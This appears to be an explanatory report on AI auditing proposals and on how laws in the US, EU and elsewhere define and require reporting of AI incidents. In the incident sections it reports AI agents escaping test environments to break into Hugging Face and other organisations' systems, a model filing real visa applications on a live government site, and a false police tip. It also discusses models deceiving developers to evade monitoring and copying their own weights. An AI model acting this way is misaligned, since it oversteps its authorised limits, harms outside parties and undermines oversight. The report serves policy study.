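# National AI Incident Reporting, Audit Oversight Boards and Auditors' Legal Access to AI Systems

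## The three-part proposal and the ideas behind it

An AI audit compares an AI system's performance with the expectations set by a law, a technical standard or the maker's own claims. Companies audit their own systems or hire consultants to do it. Journalists, academics and campaign groups also test systems, usually without the company's help and sometimes against its wishes. In 2021 Deborah Raji, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, proposed a set of American institutions to support these outside auditors.

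Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) set out a three-part plan ahead of a conference at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. A national incident reporting system would collect accounts of harm from AI and help decide which audits come first. (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025.) An independent audit oversight board would certify auditors, set standards for audits and supervise them. Certified auditors would have a legal right to see company data, and a regulator would arrange the access. Raji thought the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was well placed to do this.

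Raji arranged the parts a little differently in the talk itself, according to The Stanford Daily's *UC Berkeley Ph.D. student proposes third-party auditor system to improve AI* (2021). In that version, the board would grant access, and the third part covered what follows an audit, such as direct contact between auditors and enforcement agencies.

### What outsiders found, and how companies responded

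Many of the best-known cases of algorithmic harm came to light because someone outside the company investigated. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, analysed scores that American courts used to predict reoffending, and showed that they wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the academic paper that develops the proposal, recounts that the federal standards institute NIST had tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After an outside audit called Gender Shades, NIST measured these differences and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

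Internal audits tend to miss such things because of how companies run them. Raji told Stanford HAI that companies usually audit a system before release and design the audit around the customer, such as a police department, rather than the people the customer uses the system on. Companies also seldom publish the results. There are exceptions, such as when Amazon dropped a hiring algorithm after its own reviewers found that it discriminated against women.

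Outside auditors had no protection, though. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising system. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs. A company could also obstruct audits without legal action, by putting up a paywall or forbidding automated data collection in its terms of service. Raji and colleagues call lack of access the most significant weakness of AI auditing in 2022.

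Some investigators have found ways to study a system without access to its owners' records. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes how legal aid groups and researchers in Missouri estimated the effect of a proposed formula for allocating home care on 1,200 patients, using assessments they had home care nurses fill in. This worked, but it required a coalition and a group of willing nurses, when the formula's owners could have calculated the effect from their own records.

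### One complaint, followed through

One case in Raji's talk involved a man who lived in a motel room for almost a year because RealPage, which screens rental applicants for landlords, had wrongly matched his name to arrest records. Suppose 400 rejected applicants complain in a year about a hypothetical tool of the same kind.

On its own, each complaint looks like a clerical error, and the person who makes it can usually do little else. Raji argued that the people who know most about algorithmic harm have "the least capacity to take action on it". A federal database would put the 400 complaints side by side. Sorted by product, they might show that most of the complainants have common surnames and that the tool has confused them with strangers. That would be enough to make the tool a priority for an audit, but not to establish its error rate. If it screened 40,000 people that year, 400 false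 matches would mean one error in 100; if it screened 40 million, one in 100,000. The number of complaints may also understate the errors, because some people the tool wrongly rejected will never have learned why.

The board has already certified some auditors, perhaps including a fair-housing group that employs statisticians, and its standards now determine what they should test. Raji and colleagues recommend a narrow question, preferably one based on existing law. An auditor can determine whether a platform's advertising breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, for example, but "Is there bias?" is too vague to audit. For the screening tool, the question might be how often it attaches a criminal record to the wrong person, and whether that happens more often to some groups than to others.

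To answer it, the auditor needs a sample of past decisions with the records behind them and a way to run test names through the tool, but not a copy of the software. NIST's face recognition tests already work this way. Companies run their own models through a special interface, so NIST can test the models without the companies handing them over. Raji and colleagues call this mediated access. With it, the auditor can calculate the error rate, which couldn't be calculated from the complaints.

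The results then go to a regulator, who can order changes or impose a fine, and a summary goes into a register. Someone should also repeat the audit later. It took repeated audits to show that Facebook was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

Each part depends on the others. A board without incident reports has to choose its targets from headlines and guesswork. Without a board, the screening company has a fair reason to refuse access, since anyone, including a competitor, could claim to be an auditor. And a certified auditor with no right of access still has only the same 400 complaints. However, how much each part adds to the others has been reasoned more than measured. Raji and colleagues reviewed the evidence on each design choice separately and acknowledge that the effects may interact. For example, access may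 matter only when the auditor is also independent.

The proposal met immediate objections. Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, told the Stanford conference that some systems are so internal that no outsider can examine them, and doubted that a board would change this. A legal right of access would solve this problem only if the auditor knew that the system existed. DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist at the White House science office, worried about the burden of regulation, which in his experience of health care "really prevents innovation".

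People in the field also had doubts, mostly about the board. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 auditors, researchers and advocates and asked them to rank 13 policies. Systematic incident reporting came third, while formal accreditation of auditors and a central body to oversee AI systems both ranked in the bottom three. Most respondents preferred to leave regulation to separate agencies that know their own sectors. The survey also supports the link between reports and audits, since 18 of 43 auditors said they needed post-release harm reports and could not get them.

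### Who counts as an outside auditor

There are conventionally three types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner or someone the partner hires examines it, as when a city has a face recognition system tested for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an outsider who is meant to be independent examines the product, usually against a standard set in advance.

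Sources disagree about what counts as a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues give as an example the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, which Facebook itself engaged a non-profit organisation to carry out. *Who Audits the Auditors?* and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) use the term more strictly. They treat a contractor working for the developer as a second party and only someone with no contract at all as a third party. Under that definition, the Myanmar assessment would be a second-party audit.

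The terms of an audit matter more than what it is called. HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed documents about a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue managed the publicity, and readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. Raji and colleagues conclude that when a company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences, the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party one.

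A company that hires an outside auditor decides what to ask, which evidence the auditor sees and who reads the answer, just as a manager in charge of an internal audit does. The outside auditor also has a reason to be lenient, because it hopes to be hired again. The result can be worse than an internal audit in one respect, because the public takes an outsider's name as a sign of scrutiny. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) adopts the term "audit-washing" for audits that create an impression of accountability without the substance.

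A contract does not guarantee adequate access to the system either. In the survey, 58% of second-party auditors lacked access to data or technical details that they needed, compared with 50% of third-party auditors and none of the in-house auditors. The groups were very small (16, 11 and 12 people), so the difference between second-party and third-party auditors means little, but the difference between in-house auditors and the other two groups is harder to dismiss.

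### Five ways in which audit systems differ

Since the label reveals so little, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems from other fields by their design. They used five features:

- **Target and scope:** how someone decides whom to audit, and for what.
- **Independence:** who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must rotate.
- **Privileges:** what the auditor may see, and what protection the auditor has from retaliation.
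- **Professional standards:** who may call themselves an auditor, and what methods they must follow.
- **Action after the audit:** whether anyone must publish the results or act on them.

Three of the systems show how far apart the answers can be.

| Feature | Greenhouse gas reports, California | Clinical trials | Nursing homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | All covered companies, repeatedly | Trials that draw complaints | All homes, repeatedly |
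| Independence | Company chooses and pays; auditors rotate | Regulator chooses and pays | Regulator chooses and pays |
| Privileges | Site visits, emissions and product data, interviews | Site visits, patient records | Site visits, clinical records, surveys, interviews |
| Professional standards | Private auditors need accreditation | Public inspectors | Public inspectors |
| Action afterwards | Disclosure | Recommendations | Recommendations and disclosure |

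All 13 systems give auditors some way to see confidential information, which weakens the claim that trade secrets make AI a special case. Every third-party system that lets the company choose and pay its auditor also requires the auditor to be accredited. HireVue's audit lacked this check because nobody accredited AI auditors.

Such features matter only if someone acts on the findings. Four in five auditors in the 2022 survey had recommended changes that the company never made.

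### From decision tools to frontier models

In 2021, Raji had in mind systems that decided which people to arrest, house, hire or pay. When a decision caused harm, there was a victim who might complain, usually a right answer to check against, and often a law that applied. Much of the debate has since moved to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) and agents (models given tools through software so that they can carry out long tasks by themselves). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

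They also want auditors to examine the whole company, arguing that an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. The company may have a riskier model that only its staff use. It may change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit, making the same model behave differently. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside an agent that combines many small steps. And if thieves copy the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), they can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

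This conflicts with the advice to keep audits narrow, but each recommendation makes sense for the cases it was based on. An auditor with 400 complaints about false matches knows what to look for, whereas the worry about a new frontier model is largely about harm that nobody has reported yet. A board that wrote its standards for tenant screening would have to write different ones for frontier developers. It would also have to update those often, since Brundage and colleagues think some findings could go out of date within days or weeks.

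Public reports also contribute less. A rejected tenant knows about the rejection, but people outside a company can't report a model they don't know it is using or a theft it has kept secret, so those reports have to come from the company or its staff. The public can still see many incidents. Brundage and colleagues checked their risk categories against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and the entries that didn't fit either didn't involve frontier AI, such as those about self-driving cars, or didn't involve very significant harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes pooling reports from individuals to evaluate AI systems already in use.

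The proposals also differ on who should conduct audits. In 2022 Raji and colleagues wanted certification open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups. Auditing frontier models requires rarer skills and tighter security, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of these models. Those evaluators face problems similar to the ones raised in 2021. As of December 2025 most had black-box access, meaning that they could only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and they depended on the companies' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues also call for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms.

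The US government has so far relied on voluntary pledges. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that Duball describes as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The concerns about HireVue also began with a company hiring its own auditor, and whether these audits turn out better will depend on the terms of each contract.

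Decision tools are still in use and still causing problems. In May 2026 Stanford HAI published an article by Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana and colleagues on the first large study of hiring algorithms in real use, which found that they can produce racial bias. The two kinds of system increasingly overlap, because companies build products on frontier models. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, and that even after the model is audited, someone must still check how it behaves in a particular high-risk setting. If a landlord's screening tool ran on a frontier model, auditors could find excellent security and careful management at the developer while the tool still confused applicants with strangers who share their names.

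## What counts as a reportable AI incident

Whether a regulator learns of an AI incident can depend on a few words in a legal definition. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California already required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but state officials said the intrusion wasn't one. OpenAI did report it to the European Union, where commentators still disagree about whether it had to.

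### From hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* divides the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a flaw in a system. A situation arises when the system runs somewhere the flaw could lead to harm. The event that follows is a near miss if it could have caused harm but didn't, and a harm event if it did.

An episode at Anthropic shows how the stages connect. Anthropic told a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that it filed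 one in May and 19 in August, and that the department processed none of them.

The hazard here was a tendency to switch to a live website when the practice one was missing. It had no consequences until a page failed to load. The applications were a near miss, because officials could have spent time processing them while real applicants waited.

A law can require a report at any of these stages. If it requires reports only after harm, the regulator does not hear about the visa forms. If it includes near misses, the regulator learns that a test can reach a live government site, and can warn other developers who run similar tests. A law that included hazards might reveal the flaw before the model filed any forms, but it would also produce reports of many flaws that never lead to anything.

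Accepting only reports of serious harm can exclude most incidents. England's National Reporting and Learning System collected safety reports from hospitals and other health services for about two decades. Staff typically classed around seven in ten of the events as having caused no harm. A regulator that accepted only the events they classed as causing severe harm or death would have seen fewer than one in 100. These proportions depend on what staff chose to report, so they do not measure how often care goes wrong. AI has no comparable system. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

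### How the definitions differ

The broadest official definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It covers an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to property, communities, the environment or people's health. Disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as do breaches of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. The definition sets no minimum severity, and because it includes development, it covers a company's internal tests. It excludes near misses because some harm must have occurred.

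The AI Incident Database, the public catalogue, uses a broader definition and accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event". A catalogue can define incidents this broadly because a listing carries no penalty.

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" resembles the OECD's but sets a higher threshold for most kinds of harm. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. But any infringement of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights counts, however small. Unlike the OECD's definition, the Act's omits harm to communities. It also excludes near misses.

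Much depends on what "serious" means, but the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The European Commission has tried to clarify them in draft guidance. For property damage, the factors include how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). For environmental harm, the draft borrows from existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

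California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, names four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception.

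The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only the provision on deception can apply before anyone is harmed.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues explain that an earlier version tied safety incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has passed a law with essentially the same definition as California's, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

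In October 2026, three federal agencies took a different approach, defining a "control incident" by what an AI agent did rather than by the harm that followed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Under its definition, the agent must have taken significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions must have compromised the limits or safeguards that its operator imposed. The incident can happen in development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

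The word "uninstructed" excludes some attacks. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, whose source is an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

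The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. This differs from the usual sense of a near miss, a narrow escape from harm. The visa applications did no known harm, but by the time the model submitted them, it had probably already caused a control incident. It would have been a control near miss if, for example, a filter had blocked the model just before it submitted them.

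Other parts of the federal government use the word "incident" more loosely. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, White House officials announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They did not define an incident or explain what the penalty would be, and Curi and colleagues note that the means of enforcement were unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people that May, includes cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.)

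In 2025 Alejandro Ortega proposed requiring developers to report any event that weakens a claim in their safety case. A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough, made up of specific claims and the evidence for them. For example, if a developer claimed that its filters stop a model from helping people attack power stations, it would have to report any case where a user got such help, even if no attack followed.

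This approach fits each system without requiring legislators to foresee every way it could fail. But a developer that claims less in its safety case has less to report, so the proposal depends on someone first checking that the safety case is ambitious enough.

### Four test cases

The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face intrusion, the visa applications and two hypothetical cases. In one, thieves copy a frontier model's weights, but nobody has been hurt so far. In the other, a scoring tool wrongly refuses credit to thousands of people. Except for California's position on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the definitions, not official decisions.

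| Case | OECD | EU AI Act | California and New York | Federal control incident | Ortega's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Probably | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes, if the safety case covers testing |
| Visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | No | Probably | Yes, if the safety case covers testing |
| Stolen weights, no injury | Doubtful | Disputed | No | Only if an agent took them | Yes, if the safety case relies on secure weights |
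| Wrongful credit refusals | Yes | Yes, if they infringe fundamental-rights law | No | No | No, unless a safety case covers the tool |

#### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in-house, and the models got out of the test environment. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly and notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August and allowed an outside investigation. Hugging Face did not publicly pursue OpenAI and worked with it to repair the damage.

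GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that California officials said the intrusion fell below the state's mandatory threshold. The wording of SB 53 helps explain why. There were no reported deaths or injuries, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control, and there was no sign of catastrophic damage. The remaining provision covers deception. Its exemption for evaluations might not have helped OpenAI, which was testing hacking ability rather than deception. But the provision applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI itself in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and breaking into another company's computers doesn't meet that description on its own.

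Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state for a stronger law after the intrusion. The gap goes beyond this case. As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta knew of no breakout by an AI agent that had clearly met the state laws' definition.

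In the EU the answer is less certain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta, who cite that article, are more doubtful that the intrusion was reportable. They point out that it caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and arguably did no serious harm to property.

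The uncertainty comes partly from the Act's reliance on actual, serious harm. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which would cover an intrusion into another company's systems, but its guidance isn't binding. A company could also argue that hacked servers are not serious property damage if engineers can restore them. If an agent escaped from a test but another company's defences kept it out, there might be no harm of any kind the Act lists, even though the failure of control would be the same as if it had got in.

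The EU AI Act's treatment of unreleased models may also affect what developers must report. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If this exclusion covers internal evaluations, a developer might have no duty to report what an unreleased model does in them. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases.

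In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which first reported this, adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. When OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face incident, the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

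#### The visa applications

The visa applications don't meet the definitions that require harm, unless the time officials spent on them counts as harm. Hoefer thinks they look a lot like a control incident, because Anthropic had told the model to work in a practice environment but it acted on a live government site.

The main doubt is whether the model's actions were "significant". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the submission of a sensitive form on a real website with three other kinds of unintended action, such as working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic writes that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. A company could reasonably leave the visa forms out if "significant" refers to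 consequences, but filing official forms with a government seems significant enough if the word refers to the kind of boundary the model crossed. The federal agencies have left a common severity score for future work.

It's also unclear how many incidents there were. A regulator could count one recurring fault, two episodes three months apart or 20 separate submissions. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents, and when an incident begins and ends, as open problems for definitions generally. The counting method affects any statistics a regulator publishes, since a developer that groups its failures would appear safer than one that lists each of them.

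#### Stolen weights

If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, California and New York would not require a report under their definition. Yet that may be when a report is most useful, since the government might still have time to warn the thieves' likely targets. After an injury, investigators might struggle to link it to the stolen copy, which the thieves could be running in private.

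The OECD definition also fits the theft of a model poorly, because it requires the development, use or malfunction of an AI system to lead to harm, and in this case the model itself is stolen. In the EU, the Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches would probably cover the theft, but a company could dispute that guidance, as it could in the Hugging Face case.

Under the US federal guidance, the type of incident depends on who took the weights. Theft by a human intruder would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while an agent copying out its own weights without instructions would probably be a control incident. The agencies advise developers to pay particular attention to channels that make this kind of copying possible. Under Ortega's proposal, if a developer's safety case relies on keeping the weights secure, their theft weakens the case regardless of who took them.

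#### Wrongful credit refusals

Suppose a bank's scoring tool wrongly refuses loans to 5,000 people in a year. The tool has not escaped or acted against its operator's instructions, so this is not a control incident. It also doesn't threaten mass casualties and may not be a frontier model, so the state laws don't apply.

The OECD definition covers this case most easily. The refusals are a "series of events", and they may harm communities or breach laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the AI Act, the reason for the errors matters. If the tool turned down women more often than men with the same finances, it might infringe anti-discrimination law, which would be enough to make the case reportable. If its errors were random, the provider could argue that no right was at stake, even though the applicants would be no better off than if the tool had discriminated.

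The AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use. The European Commission originally expected the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. Once the duty applies, providers will have to report an incident when they establish a causal link between their system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to Taylor Wessing. A single refused loan is unlikely to reveal such a link, so someone has to compare refusals, as with the tenant-screening complaints.

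### Near misses and internal tests

The events of 2026 are a strong reason to include internal tests. The Hugging Face intrusion and the visa applications both began in internal tests. Fischer and Presta report a third case, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. A law that covered only released products could have missed all three, including those that affected other organisations.

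GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. It observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. Several jurisdictions already required reporting at the time. This suggests that the legal duties did not make the incidents public, though companies may have reported them to regulators confidentially.

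The argument for reporting near misses is that they reveal weaknesses before those weaknesses do damage. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. Near misses can also show which safeguards work, because they include attempts that a safeguard blocked. There may have been an early warning before the Hugging Face intrusion. Huxiu reports that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue. A near-miss rule might have alerted a regulator to this two months before the intrusion, but only if the staff had recognised what they were seeing.

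But a broad rule could easily produce too many reports. The federal agencies advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. If that is right, a large developer could see control near misses every day. Sidhu and colleagues describe how companies already need people to sort through large numbers of automated alerts. A duty to report every near miss would shift much of that work to a government office that knows less about the systems. Hospitals also receive many reports of harmless events, but they have had decades to develop categories for them.

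More alerts don't guarantee better detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic did not detect it until late September, so even the broadest definition of a reportable incident could not have produced a report before then.

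Vague wording is a bigger problem in a law than in voluntary guidance. A company that misjudges what "significant" means in the federal guidance faces no penalty under it. Under a binding law it might be fined, so a cautious company would report almost everything, while a less cautious one would argue that almost nothing qualified. Basing the definition on a company's own rules is also a problem, because agents have fewer rules to break if their operator sets fewer limits. The federal agencies partly address this by including "implicit" policies, but violations of unwritten rules are harder to prove.

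These problems are a reason to treat different events differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that few reporting systems both learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because fear of penalties discourages reporting. It suggests governments may need a separate system for each purpose. Near misses that never leave a company's own computers would suit the system meant for learning, and the company could submit them in regular summaries.

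A clearer trigger for the mandatory system would be to require a developer to report whenever one of its agents, without instruction, acts on a system that belongs to someone else and lies outside the agent's assigned task. This would cover the Hugging Face and visa form cases without anyone having to decide whether the harm was serious. It would also cover many trivial cases, such as an agent filling in the wrong web form, so it would need a short list of exceptions. Stolen weights need a separate rule, which California could create by removing the requirement of death or injury from its existing provision.

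These rules would still not cover the credit tool. Covering it would require a definition closer to the OECD's, with a threshold based on both how many people a system has wrongly affected and how badly it has hurt any one of them.

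## Legal duties to report incidents

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only American law in force that requires frontier developers to report AI incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Congress has not passed a reporting law. The European Union has required incident reports from the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. A second EU duty, for high-risk systems, will have little practical effect until December 2027.

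### Three clocks

A developer may detect an incident long after it happens and report it later still. Hoefer gives the example of a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong, and none of the state or EU reporting periods starts that early. The tip probably fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. If it had qualified, California's 15 days would have started in late September. A report in early October would probably have met that deadline, but it might have missed New York's 72-hour deadline by a few days. New York's law could have saved the police about a week, but not the two months.

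In other cases the delay came after detection. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, then waited a month before telling the government by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A 72-hour deadline would help in a case like this, particularly if the first report can be incomplete.

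States also differ in what starts the reporting deadline. California counts from "discovering" the incident, which gives a company some room to say that it was still working out what had happened. New York counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. In New York and Illinois, a developer that has the facts can't postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion. But a developer that monitors its agents poorly may learn the facts later than a careful competitor would, or never, and its deadline doesn't start until it does.

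The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has fields for the date of the incident, the date and time of detection, the date the company realised it had to report, and the date of the report. A regulator could use these to measure the delay at each stage. The American state laws require the report to include only the date of the incident. A California official who received a report ten weeks after an incident could not tell whether the company had been unaware of the incident or undecided about reporting it.

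The table compares the main deadlines. The three state laws also have a 24-hour rule for emergencies.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | State digital office | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | From January 2027 |
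| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief | From January 2027 |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 |
| EU, high-risk systems | System providers | National authority or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | In practice from December 2027 |
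| China, generative AI rules | Service providers | Government authorities | No fixed number of days | Since August 2023 |

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a report needs to include only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company can amend the report later. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, but the state is only required to review those from developers.

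New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), is nearly identical but sets a shorter deadline. Reports go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the office opened an online portal on 10 November for large developers to register before the law takes effect. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

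The fines are small for large AI developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). A $1 million fine is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $10 billion a year. In both states, only the attorney general can seek the fine, and New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue under it.

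The public will learn little from the reports. All three states exempt them from public-records requests, though officials may share them with other parts of government. California must publish an anonymised summary of the combined reports every year, starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Because the laws cover only a handful of companies, a summary of one or two incidents would either be very vague or reveal which company was involved. California's first summary may have no incidents to cover, because no known breakout by an AI agent has clearly met the definition.

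Large developers have another duty that may be more informative. They must send New York and Illinois a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. California has a confidential channel for the same kind of summary. These assessments could include tests that went wrong without hurting anyone, which the incident definition leaves out, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

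### The EU's two duties

The AI Act has separate rules for providers of models and providers of high-risk systems. Article 55 requires providers of models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

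The Act doesn't define "undue delay", but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines. Developers that sign it promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. In November 2025 the Commission published a form that follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

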